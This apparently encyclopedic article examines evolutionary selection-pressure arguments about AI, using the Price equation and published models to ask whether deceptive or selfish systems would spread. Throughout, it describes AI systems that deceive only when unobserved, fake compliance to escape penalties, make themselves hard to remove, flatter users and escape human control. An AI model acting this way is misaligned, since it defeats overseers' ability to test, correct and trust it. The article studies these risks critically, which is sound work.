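# Selection-pressure arguments about AI: what they show, and how they become claims that an outcome is inevitable or acceptable

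## What selection-pressure arguments about AI claim

According to selection-pressure arguments about artificial intelligence, competition will shape future AI systems more than their designers' wishes will. The logic comes from evolutionary biology. When variants compete, the traits of those that last and multiply become common in the population, even if nobody wanted those traits. Writers on AI risk use this logic to predict AI systems that deceive people and seek power, and firms that cut corners to build them.

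In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tells a fictional story in which companies give business goals to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents usually do the same work equally well, but the second also has illegal options, so it earns more when an offence would be profitable and go unnoticed. Its owner expands and competitors adopt similar agents, so lawless AI can spread without anyone having wanted it.

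Extra options help an agent only if it judges well when to use them. An agent that underrates the chance of discovery will run up fines that its law-abiding rival never pays, and customers who can inspect the instructions may prefer the strict agent. Hendrycks allows for part of this, since one version of the lax instruction has the agent weigh fines against profits. The argument therefore describes a tendency that holds where detection is poor, fines are small and buyers cannot inspect the instructions, and only evidence from actual markets can show how often those conditions are met.

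### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of the conditions for selection, and Hendrycks applies a version of it to AI. Members of a population must differ (variation), later versions must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Fitness here means only the rate at which a variant persists and multiplies in a given environment, and does not measure how good the variant is. AI development seems to meet all three conditions easily. Companies run many different systems, new models reuse the designs and data of their predecessors, and some products spread much further than others.

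Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, stressed that the conditions for selection assume very little. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, an AI market could grow fast enough for every firm in it to prosper while the mix of systems shifted towards those that multiplied fastest.

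In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) showed that the common claim that the three conditions suffice for evolution by natural selection has counterexamples in all its standard wordings. Lewontin's 1970 wording requires fitness itself to be inherited. Yet if tall people have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if its own tall and short members reproduce equally. Other wordings measure fitness by the number of offspring, without accounting for how quickly they are produced. Suppose every individual of type A splits in two each day, while every individual of type B takes two days to do so. Each leaves two offspring, so by this measure they are equally fit, but after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32.

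The conditions are therefore a useful approximation when other things are equal, but they are sufficient only for some change in the make-up of a population. They do not determine the direction or size of that change. Its size is described by the Price equation, an identity that separates the effect of selection on a trait's average from the effect of changes made in copying.

### Selfishness without intent

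These arguments most often predict that AI systems will be selfish, in a technical sense. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. Cuckoos, for example, lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Neither animal has to know anything about genes, and an AI system could likewise be selfish without intending to be or having an inner life. The definition is so broad that Hendrycks says an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, though an economist might see an ordinary sale of useful software.

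In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that this vocabulary misleads. It is not strictly wrong to say that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears that people find irresistible, but this does not mean that spaniels are domineering. For an AI system that understands its own situation, the philosophers use "selfish" in a sense closer to the everyday one, meaning that the system counts its own continued existence among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Selection bears directly only on the behavioural sense of the word, because a system spreads through what it does. Showing that a system has a will to survive takes a further argument about how such behaviour arises inside a machine.

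### What varies and spreads

Saying that competition selects "AI systems" is imprecise, because Lewontin's principles apply to anything that varies, reproduces and inherits traits, and in AI, things at every scale could qualify.

The smallest things that selection is said to act on are a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Training repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction raises the model's score. This is selection only by analogy, since the usual method changes one model step by step instead of choosing among many. Selection among prompts is closer to biological selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents that all ran on the same fixed language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Agents that went bankrupt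 were removed and replaced by agents with altered copies of profitable agents' prompts.

Released products form another population. Boudry and Friederich describe most new products as descending from earlier ones, with buyers' choices deciding which lines continue. The firms and states that build or deploy the products form a higher level, and civilisations with different values form a higher one still. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adds lineages of AI systems that design their own successors, a unit that cuts across these levels. In its account, humans decide, at least at first, which lineages get computing power.

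Selection at one level can work against selection at another. In Lewontin's example, a mutant particle outcompetes its normal counterpart inside the fungus *Aspergillus*. A fungus with only the mutant particle dies, so selection among fungi limits the mutant's spread. Similarly, a sales agent that lies to customers could beat honest agents inside a company while ruining the company. Whether competition favours deception in this case depends on whether one is comparing agents or companies.

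### Disappearance, imitation and anticipation

Writers also use "selection" for several ways in which a population can come to consist of winners. In the simplest, the losers disappear, as firms do when they go bankrupt and models do when they go out of service. Godfrey-Smith calls the pure form of this "culling", such as when a disease kills one type faster than another. He treats it as only a part of evolution by natural selection, because nothing has reproduced yet. Culling by itself can only change the proportions of types that already exist.

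Losers can also survive by imitating winners. Hendrycks expects corporations with weaker designs to copy stronger ones, much as TikTok's competitors adopted its short clips. Imitation can spread traits faster than bankruptcy does, since firms only have to change their practices. But it also passes traits between unrelated lines of descent, and Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less effect as those lines mix. Imitators can also choose which traits to copy. A firm that studies a successful rival might copy its agent's planning software but leave out the instruction about not getting caught, provided the firm can tell which of the two produced the profits.

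Anticipation of selection can also change behavior before anyone has won or lost. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, observes that powers which expect worthwhile activities to put them at a competitive disadvantage may cut back on them in advance. A result that selection would have taken a long time to bring about can then appear at once. Because this depends on beliefs about who would win, it can happen just as easily when those beliefs are false. If every AI company became convinced that careful companies lose, they might all drop their precautions, even if being careful would never have put them at a disadvantage in the market.

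Selection is also easy to confuse with learning, in which a system changes in response to its own results. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts and revise themselves as they went, and the agents became more deceptive. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that this is change within individuals, with no selection among them. The result is still evidence that competition can reward deceit, but not that deceivers would spread through a population by surviving and being copied.

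### Instrumental convergence is a separate argument

A better-known argument for a similar conclusion is instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a capable agent reasons to stay in operation, gather resources and seek power, because these help with almost anything else it might want. Boudry and Friederich trace it to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, among others, and explicitly set it aside as a different line of reasoning.

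A machine with a goal and the ability to plan could seek power for instrumental reasons even if it were the only one and was never copied. Selection requires at least two variants but no planning. In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, the population adapted even though the agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the rule that decided their survival.

The two arguments also fail in different circumstances. Building a machine with harmless goals would answer the worry about instrumental convergence, at least for that machine, but not the worry about selection. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Ending competition among developers would remove the selection pressure but would not affect instrumental convergence. A demonstration that a model resists shutdown in pursuit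 of some task is therefore not direct evidence for a claim about what markets favour.

### From Samuel Butler to the present

The idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, published a mock-solemn letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch newspaper The Press. Butler suggested that usefulness to humans does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, so watches might one day make clocks extinct. He argued that people were breeding their own successors by improving machines, and that the machines' eventual supremacy was simply a question of time. He supposed that humans would probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals, but then demanded the immediate destruction of every machine.

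Bostrom's 2004 paper argued against the assumption that evolution tends towards better things. It described futures in which competition eliminates conscious minds, or everything they enjoy, while technology and complexity keep increasing. Ten years later, the blogger Scott Alexander extended the idea well beyond evolution in the essay "Meditations on Moloch", named for a god who demanded child sacrifice. Alexander described a pattern that fits arms races and sweatshops as well as animals. Someone gains an advantage by giving up something everyone values, the others must follow or drop out, and in the end all are in roughly the same position as before, but without what they gave up. The image has lasted. In *"Moloch's bargain"?*, the linguistics blog Language Log traced the title of a 2025 paper on AI by El and Zou to Alexander's essay.

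Hendrycks then gave the argument an explicitly Darwinian form, and biologists have since joined the debate. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could themselves evolve. Boudry replied in a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that selection does not necessarily make a system selfish. That depends on what the pressures are and who controls reproduction. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists note that he agrees uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a grave threat but disputes how close it is.

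### Five claims of rising strength

These writers are not all asserting the same thing. Applied to the two agents in Hendrycks's story, their statements sort into five claims:

1. There is a pressure: firms tend to keep and copy the agent that avoids getting caught more than the agent that obeys the law.
2. If nobody opposes the pressure, it prevails, and agents of the lax kind take over.
3. It will in fact prevail.
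4. Nobody can stop it.
5. The outcome is acceptable.

To support the first claim, researchers must show by measurement that the lax agents spread faster, and that they do so because of their laxity rather than some bias in the copying. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues added an experimental condition in which agents dropped out at random. The second claim also requires that the pressure be strong enough and last long enough, and that no other pressure, such as customers' dislike of scandal, cancel it. Many of the gravest warnings go no further than this second claim. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent systems competing and reproducing without human supervision would endanger humanity. Szathmáry's warning, in a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, begins with the words "If we fail to act".

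The third claim also requires predicting that opposition will be absent or will fail. That is a forecast about governments, companies and voters, and evolutionary theory offers little help with it. Hendrycks's wording shows how easily a reader can miss this step. In the paper, he writes that Darwinism "will apply to AIs" but says only that this "could" lead to bad outcomes. Elsewhere he forecasts that the most influential agents will likely be selfish, but he also grants that unprecedented coordination could thwart selection.

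The fourth claim is much stronger than a forecast. People may fail to prevent something they could have prevented, so evidence that nobody is acting does not show that action would be useless. Bostrom thinks that steering evolution would require global coordination, but that no fundamental principle makes it impossible.

The fifth claim requires a moral premise, which facts about fitness cannot supply. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogen would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good. The fifth claim also does not follow from the fourth, since people can deplore what they cannot prevent. Butler's remark that humans would be better off under the machines is at least the right kind of argument, because it appeals to how people would fare and not to which side would win. He based it on the kindness he thought people showed to cattle and sheep.

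## How much selection can change a population of AI systems

Lewontin's three conditions can hold whether selection is strong or weak. A trait that spreads one part in a million faster than its rivals meets them, and so does a trait that doubles every week. The slower trait might need longer to spread than people will keep using the technology, and very little interference could cancel its advantage. An argument from selection pressure to an outcome therefore needs one figure for the strength of selection and another for whatever works against it. The Price equation, which George Price developed around 1970, separates these two quantities.

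### The Price equation

The equation compares a population before and after a round of copying. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Sort the systems into types and number the types i. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, has fitness wᵢ and scores zᵢ on the trait of interest. Let W stand for the average fitness and Z for the average score. After one round, the descendants of type i make up the share

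qᵢ′ = qᵢ wᵢ / W

so any type with above-average fitness gains ground. Descendants need not match their parents, so let zᵢ′ be the average score among the descendants of type i. The change in the population's average is then

ΔZ = Σ qᵢ′ zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢ zᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σ qᵢ′ zᵢ, and regrouping, splits the change in two:

ΔZ = Σ (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) zᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The sum on the left is the change that would occur if every descendant were a perfect copy and only the shares moved. The sum on the right is the change in the trait between parents and descendants. In statistical notation the same equation reads

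ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w Δz)/W

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when types with more of the trait also leave more copies. E is the average over the population, and Δz is the change in the trait from a type to its descendants. The average trait changes by a selection term, which measures how strongly the trait is associated with being copied, plus a copying term, which measures how much copying alters the trait and gives more weight to types with more descendants.

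The selection term does not show why a trait spreads. If deceptive systems happened to be cheaper to run, and buyers cared only about price, deception would still spread because it was correlated with lower running costs. The copying term covers everything the selection term leaves out. Frank's examples even include lightning strikes. For AI systems, it would include retraining, redesign, safety patches and any changes customers make to a model after buying it.

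Some biologists think the equation is empty. Nowak and Highfield called it the equivalent of a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to win by scoring one more goal than your opponent. Frank accepts the word "tautology", which he had used himself, but replies that much of statistics consists of rewriting one quantity in a more useful form. He also grants that the equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. It describes any change exactly after the fact, but forecasting next year's population requires added assumptions about that year's fitnesses and copying.

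### Deceptive and candid systems

Suppose that 20% of AI systems are deceptive and the rest are candid, and that people copy the deceptive ones 1.1 times as often. Average fitness is then 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.02, so after one round the deceptive share is 0.22/1.02, or 21.6%. The Price equation gives the same answer. If a deceptive system scores 1 and a candid one 0, the average score is the deceptive share. The covariance between score and fitness is 0.016, and dividing it by the average fitness of 1.02 gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points.

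If nothing else happens, the ratio of deceptive to candid systems grows by 10% every round. Deceptive systems become the majority after 15 rounds, pass 99% after 63, and approach 100%. A smaller advantage has the same result but takes longer. At 1% instead of 10%, deceptive systems would need 140 rounds to become the majority.

Suppose developers now find 5% of the new deceptive copies in each round and make them candid. The copying term becomes −(0.22 × 0.05)/1.02, or −1.1 points, and the first round raises the deceptive share only to 20.5%. As deception spreads, deceptive systems make up more of the average, so their fitness advantage over it shrinks, while developers still correct 5% of deceptive copies each round. After correction, the number of deceptive systems multiplies by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 per round. Their share stops changing when average fitness equals 1.045, which happens at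 a share of 45%. A population that began at 80% would also fall to 45%.

In this balance, selection does the damage and copying repairs it. Biologists often see the reverse, which *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes as selection improving a trait while faulty transmission degrades it.

Each further percentage point of correction lowers the final share of deceptive systems by 11 points. Above a correction rate of about 9.1% (1 − 1/1.1), deceptive systems multiply more slowly than candid ones even when they are rare, so they die out. Deceptive systems have the same 10% advantage in all of these cases, yet the population can end up entirely deceptive, 45% deceptive or entirely candid. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the correction rate as well as the advantage.

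### What the example assumes

The example treats the population as large enough for luck to average out, which is harmless enough. Its other assumptions matter more.

One assumption is that deception brings the same advantage in every round. Suppose instead that people copy deceptive systems 1.6 times as often as candid ones in quiet rounds and 0.6 times as often in the round after a scandal, and that the two kinds of round alternate. The average is still 1.1, but each pair of rounds multiplies the ratio of deceptive to candid systems by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so deception slowly disappears.

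Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model a starker case in which all copies of an agent face the same situation at the same time. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and only copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. A copy that always does the task has the best individual odds of reproducing, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, 80% of copies do the task and 20% obey the rule.

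Another assumption is that candid systems have only candid descendants. If 1% of their copies turned deceptive each round, perhaps through careless retraining, a correction rate of 10% would no longer eliminate deception, and the deceptive share of the population would settle at about 23%.

The most fragile assumption is that correction finds and removes the trait. If half of the corrected copies only learned to hide their deception, and developers caught them again at the same rate as before, the real correction rate would be 2.5% and the deceptive share would settle at 72.5%. If developers could never catch the copies that had learned to hide it, those copies would keep their full 10% advantage and eventually replace the rest of the population.

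*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a related problem, using a model in which people reduce the copying of any system they judge to be serving itself. A system can serve itself openly, comply, fake compliance, or spread outside human control. In the paper's numerical illustration, complying reduces a system's copies by 10%, faking compliance by 15%, and escaping by 20%, and people's judgments are wrong one time in ten. Honest compliance then produces the most copies only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a condemned system's copies. Open self-service does better under a milder penalty, and faking does better under a harsher one because false alarms reduce the copies of honest systems but not of fakers. Developers who respond to deception with harsher penalties may therefore select for systems that fake compliance, unless they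 also reduce their errors.

### From rounds to years

Hendrycks argues that selection could change AI systems quickly because the amount of change depends on the number of generations, not the time they take. He writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. Lo and Zhao count a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year. At that rate, the 15 rounds that give deceptive systems a majority in the example would take about four to fifteen years.

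The two estimates differ so much because they count different events. A program may be able to edit its own code a thousand times an hour, but selection also requires that some versions leave more copies than others. A round of selection can be as short as an automatic test if that test determines which versions survive. When survival depends on profits and fines, it may take months to learn which version did better, and any edits made in the meantime change the program without selection among them.

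Populations can also change quickly by means other than selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) simulates a population whose environment has just changed, so that only one member in 10,000 behaves in the way that now works best. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the growth shortfall caused by poor adaptation. If the other members can also learn and pass on what they learned, it takes 22 generations. If they also invent and test one variant of themselves per generation, it takes about six. The parameters are illustrative, but the ranking holds whenever learning is effective enough.

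In the Price equation, inherited learning and self-redesign both belong to the copying term. Selection may therefore account for the smaller part of the change in AI systems that can do these things, and a forecast based on selection alone could be wrong about the direction of change as well as its speed. Learning and self-redesign are faster than selection but no safer. Lo and Zhao show that when variants are judged by a faulty standard, more searching only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. In their model, natural selection eventually repairs the damage, sometimes very slowly, but only because a lineage with the right behaviour was present from the start.

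### Fisher's theorem

One famous result seems to give evolution a direction. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. A simple version follows from the Price equation if the trait of interest is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which cannot be negative. If copying changes nothing, the copying term vanishes and

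ΔW = Var(w)/W

so average fitness rises until no variation is left. In the example without correction, it goes from 1.02 to just under 1.022 in the first round and ends at 1.1.

The rise in average fitness in the example comes entirely from the spread of deception, so it doesn't show a law of progress. It also depends on faithful copying. With correction at 5%, the average fitness of a population that starts out 80% deceptive falls from 1.08 to 1.045, and users are better off because fewer systems deceive them.

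In biology, mutation usually lowers fitness, and heavy mutation can change which type wins. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, gives a formula for this in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Fitness can be drawn as the height of a landscape in which every point is a possible design. A population on a tall, narrow peak keeps producing offspring that are much less fit, while offspring born on a broad hill are mostly almost as fit as their parents. If designs vary in two dimensions and a typical mutation is as wide as the tall peak, the formula gives the population there a growth rate of 38% of the peak's height. A population on a hill half as high and ten times as wide grows at about 45% of the tall peak's height, so it outgrows the population on the peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, which biologists call survival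 of the flattest.

### Programs that design their successors

An AI system that designs its own successor might change almost everything in one step, far outside the range where Fisher's theorem holds. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with a tree. Each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors, which then design successors of their own, and the branches never rejoin. The number of programs that would fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so returning to an earlier design by accident is practically impossible. People don't control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness.

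Fitness need not rise in such a tree. In Harris's simplest case, every program designs exactly one successor, which is slightly less fit than its designer. Fitness can then fall towards zero, because there is never a second candidate to select. He admits that this looks odd, since it is unclear why a capable system would design a worse one. But a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards a much better design.

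In the long run, the outcome depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants grows per generation. For example, program A might have fitness 3 and descendants that all have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and descendants that all have fitness 2. After one generation, A's line is three times the size of B's. After ten generations, A's line is still at 3, while B's has reached 512. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's line takes over even though A itself had the higher fitness.

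A descendant's exponent can be lower than its parent's but not higher, because the parent's line includes the descendant's. When every line has a well-defined exponent, evolution works by eliminating branches whose exponent falls below that of the first program. Such a branch's share of the population shrinks towards zero, even if the branch does well for a while.

To make fitness rise reliably, Harris has to add an assumption he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has a ceiling, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness that any line can reach. This happens because locked copies lose no fitness in copying, so the copying term is zero for them and Fisher's logic applies again. A weaker assumption, that each program has at least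 probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself, guarantees only that long-run growth won't fall below η times the highest reachable fitness. Average fitness may still rise and fall forever.

Exact copying is easy for software, and developers do keep their old models, so something like locking is plausible. Harris proves that, with a ceiling on fitness, locked copies eventually make up nearly the whole population, so the systems that reliably reach the ceiling have practically stopped designing anything new. Without a ceiling, the guarantee fails, and useless programs can keep reappearing in large numbers. The theorem also gives no time frame, and it treats a program's fitness as permanent, but a new law or a change in what customers want could make last year's best program a poor one.

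### When deception adds to fitness

Harris applies the theorem to deception. He describes each program by its capability and its strategy for deceiving human evaluators, and assumes that its fitness is the sum of a contribution from each. He also assumes that the two traits evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With locking and a ceiling, both contributions then rise to their maximum.

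For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 2, the highest reachable fitness is 12, which requires the maximum of both. The population converges on the highest reachable fitness, so it converges on programs with the most capability and the most deception. It would do the same if deception contributed only 0.01, though it would take far longer.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that deception and capability are independent. Suppose that keeping up a deception limited a program's capability to 7. Deceptive programs would then total at most 9, an honest program could still reach 10, and the same theorem would predict an honest population. The result also depends on locking, because a locked deceptive program stays deceptive, which rules out the kind of correction that held the share at 45% in the earlier example. Harris proves that deception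 prevails if it is rewarded, does not reduce capability and cannot be edited out. Whether it is rewarded depends on how people evaluate AI systems, so he suggests relying on objective tests instead of human judgment.

### Cowen's request for a model

Hendrycks's 2023 argument was almost entirely verbal, and the economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and he could not see why someone who put the probability of doom above 80% had not built one. In particular, he wanted a model to reflect that people, at least for a while, will copy and recommend the AIs that please them. He also wanted it to let people use principal-agent contracts, in which an employer gives someone with different interests a reason to do the job well. Cowen added that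 if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would also affect which ones spread.

Harris's model partly meets Cowen's first request. People control fitness in it, so the AIs that please them multiply, and the result on deception shows how this can go wrong when a system can please people by fooling them. But people appear only as a fixed rule for allocating computing power. They do not share their experiences, change suppliers or become suspicious, and there is no market of separate buyers, which was the part Cowen cared about most. The model does not meet Cowen's second request, because its programs do not respond to incentives and nobody offers them a contract. Harris acknowledges that he also left out communication between AIs, coalitions and the merging of code from different lines.

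Lo and Zhao come closer to capturing the human role, because the people in their model can reward helpful systems and restore them after failures. Suppose people identify the right systems 80% of the time, and a reward adds a fifth to a system's normal growth. Selection then favours complete helpfulness as long as being helpful reduces that growth by no more than 12%. Cowen hoped a model might reveal this sort of way out, although Lo and Zhao's model still involves no contracts.

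However, a model alone does not give a probability of doom. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values for their main parameters and counted how often selection favoured enough helpfulness for humans to survive alongside a growing AI population. It did so in 2.4% of combinations with their baseline ranges, and in 99.7% when they made shared failures more frequent, human judgment more accurate, and helpfulness less of a disadvantage to AI systems, and assumed that humans need less of it. They warn against reading either figure as a forecast, since nobody has good estimates of the parameters.

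## Why selection is expected to favour selfish and deceptive AI systems

A model in which deceptive systems spread has to assume that deception pays. Hendrycks's 2023 paper gives reasons to expect that it will. In slides for a lecture, Hendrycks (2024) reduced the argument to three numbered steps, one of which depends on a claim about altruism that the paper defends at length. With that claim written out, the argument runs:

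1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The special conditions in which it produces altruism will not hold between AI systems and humans.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The argument's conclusion is about how much influence AI systems have, but selection changes how many copies of them there are. A customer-service agent might have a million copies running and make no important decisions, while a single system helps to direct an army. Hendrycks connects the two by assuming that firms and governments will give the most authority to the agents that bring them the most success. The connection therefore depends on how well they judge success.

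### Natural and artificial selection

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may dominate even though people build and choose every AI system, because competition leaves them little real choice. When a manager picks an agent because it keeps the firm in business, Hendrycks counts that decision as natural selection too, since market pressure drove it. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

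This makes the claim easier to accept but weakens the inference that selection will favour selfish systems. A hospital that buys the diagnostic system with the fewest errors is also responding to competition, but its choice does not favour a selfish system. The evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes from animals whose mating no breeder controls, such as lions and cuckoos. Boudry and Friederich rely on this difference when they object that AI systems are still domesticated.

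### When breaking rules pays

In the story of the two business agents, the lax agent's gain depends on what its illegal options are worth. Suppose an ordinary task earns $100, and one task in 50 offers an illegal shortcut worth an extra $1,000. If the authorities catch one shortcut in ten and fine the firm $5,000 each time, the firm gains an average of $500 per shortcut. That is $10 per task over 50 tasks, or a 10% advantage.

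With a fine of $10,000, the shortcut gains nothing on average. With a higher fine, a well-informed agent avoids the shortcut and earns the same as the law-abiding agent. A badly informed agent can do worse. If the fine is $5,000 but the authorities catch three shortcuts in ten, an agent that expects them to catch only one in ten will keep taking shortcuts and lose an average of $500 on each.

The lax agent's reputation matters too. If wary customers took just over 9% of its business elsewhere, its 10% advantage would disappear.

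An essay on the website Human Progress argues that selection pressures on AI currently favour mostly unselfishness, because customers want friendly, accurate systems and companies cater to them. This pressure works against faults that customers notice and dislike. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), selection for usefulness makes AI systems submissive and sycophantic, with no desire to dominate anyone. It warns that chatbots confirm people's delusions, which has already contributed to cases of psychosis and suicide.

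Hendrycks also expects flattery to spread. He lists both being useful and appearing useful among the traits that help a product succeed, and notes that people who reward the answers they believe will reward false answers whenever they are mistaken. Lawbreaking benefits an agent only where enforcement is poor. Flattery needs weaker conditions, since people only have to enjoy it and not see how it harms them.

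### Oversight

Hendrycks expects firms to check AI systems' work carefully at first, stop checking after months or years in which nothing needed correcting, and then assign vaguer tasks. A firm whose AI has produced good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year may simply ask it for a new campaign. Later the firm may give it a bank account, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Competitors that refuse to do the same fall behind.

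Some agents will also be harder to remove than others. If a firm can switch off one agent without disruption, while another is tied into its daily operations, the firm is more likely to keep the second when it makes cuts, even if that agent never planned to make itself hard to remove.

An AI agent's clean record is weaker evidence of its reliability than it looks. If 1,000 randomly checked outputs contain no errors, the firm using the agent can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.3%, but only for work done under the same conditions. If the agent can tell when people are checking, the record does not show how it will behave when they stop.

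Whether a firm stops checking an AI system's work depends on the system's record and on how much its errors would harm the firm. A firm might accept a 0.3% error rate in advertising copy but not in drug doses. Hendrycks himself cites American commercial aviation, where airlines compete hard, but a regulator approves every design and deaths fell by 95% in 20 years. Competition is most likely to remove oversight where errors do little harm or the harm falls on somebody else. Removing oversight lowers the rate at which people correct deceptive agents, which lets any advantage those agents already have take effect.

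Hendrycks cites the growing opacity of AI systems as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. Large language models have since developed abilities that their makers did not anticipate. Developers gave up transparency for performance. But opacity was a correlated trait, which spread because it came with better performance, not because anyone wanted it. An equally capable transparent program would probably have sold at least as well. This history shows that developers accept risks to get ahead, but not that selfish systems have an advantage.

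### What tests remove

Developers can discard only the systems that fail their tests, so testing removes only the deception they can detect. Hendrycks compares this with Volkswagen, which installed software that made its cars run more cleanly during official emissions tests than on the road. The regulators wanted clean cars but rewarded carmakers for passing the test.

The cars gained nothing from the cheating. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in the biological sense must serve someone's or something's interests, and here those interests were the company's. The case shows that tests reward manufacturers for cheating, which is worrying, but it does not show that a machine would cheat for its own benefit.

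Human evolution is a closer parallel. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, whom Hendrycks cites, explains that people with predatory tendencies usually restrain themselves when punishment is likely, and so pass those tendencies on to their children. Similarly, Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* how attempts to eradicate pests and bacteria can favour those that evade the treatment.

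Suppose that 60 of 100 AI systems are candid, 30 deceive people clumsily, and 10 deceive people only when nobody is checking. If a test catches nine in ten of the clumsy deceivers and those systems are removed, 60 candid systems, 3 clumsy deceivers and 10 careful ones remain. The test was worth running, because deceivers have fallen from 40% of the population to 18%. But more than three-quarters of the remaining deceivers are careful ones, and running the same test again will not remove them.

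The size of the problem depends on how many systems can tell they are being tested. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher at OpenAI warns that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to learn how the models would behave unobserved. If that is right, good test results will become less reassuring as models improve.

Unlike human societies, developers can run exact copies of one system through thousands of situations and examine its internal workings. Hendrycks doubts that checking a system's honesty would be enough, because a system might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe. He compares this to human self-deception, citing a finding that 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. The analogy shows how an honesty test could fail, but not how often it would.

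### Fast generations

Hendrycks adds that rapid turnover will strengthen selection. This supports his argument only indirectly, because rapid turnover would spread honesty just as quickly if selection favoured it. People cannot examine thousands of new versions an hour, so survival would have to depend on automatic measures, which may be easier for deceptive systems to fool than human reviewers.

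He also says that anyone who expects selection to be weak must argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, come in few kinds and face little competition. But even strong selection can fail to decide the outcome, because developers may correct deceptive copies faster than selection spreads them.

### Reciprocity

Natural selection has also produced altruism, which in biology means reducing one's own reproduction to increase another's. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and in some chain-forming bacteria about one cell in ten dies to supply the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks therefore has to explain why the processes behind such behaviour would not make AI systems kind to humans.

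One of these processes is direct reciprocity, in which individuals help those who are likely to return the favour. According to Martin Nowak's 2006 paper *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, on which Hendrycks draws, direct reciprocity can sustain helping only if the chance of another encounter is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If a favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 4 to the receiver, that chance must be above one in four.

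Hendrycks accepts that AI systems might trade favours with one another, and with humans for as long as humans have something to offer. He expects them to stop cooperating with humans once AI is far more capable, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates his argument and adds that involving humans would only slow AI systems down, so they would have no more reason to cooperate with us than we have to cooperate with gorillas.

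A more capable party can still gain from exchange with a less capable one. A surgeon who types faster than anyone else in the hospital still benefits from an assistant, because time spent typing is time away from surgery. This reasoning fails for AI if another copy of the system can do the work for less than a human needs to live on, or if explaining the task to a human takes longer than doing it.

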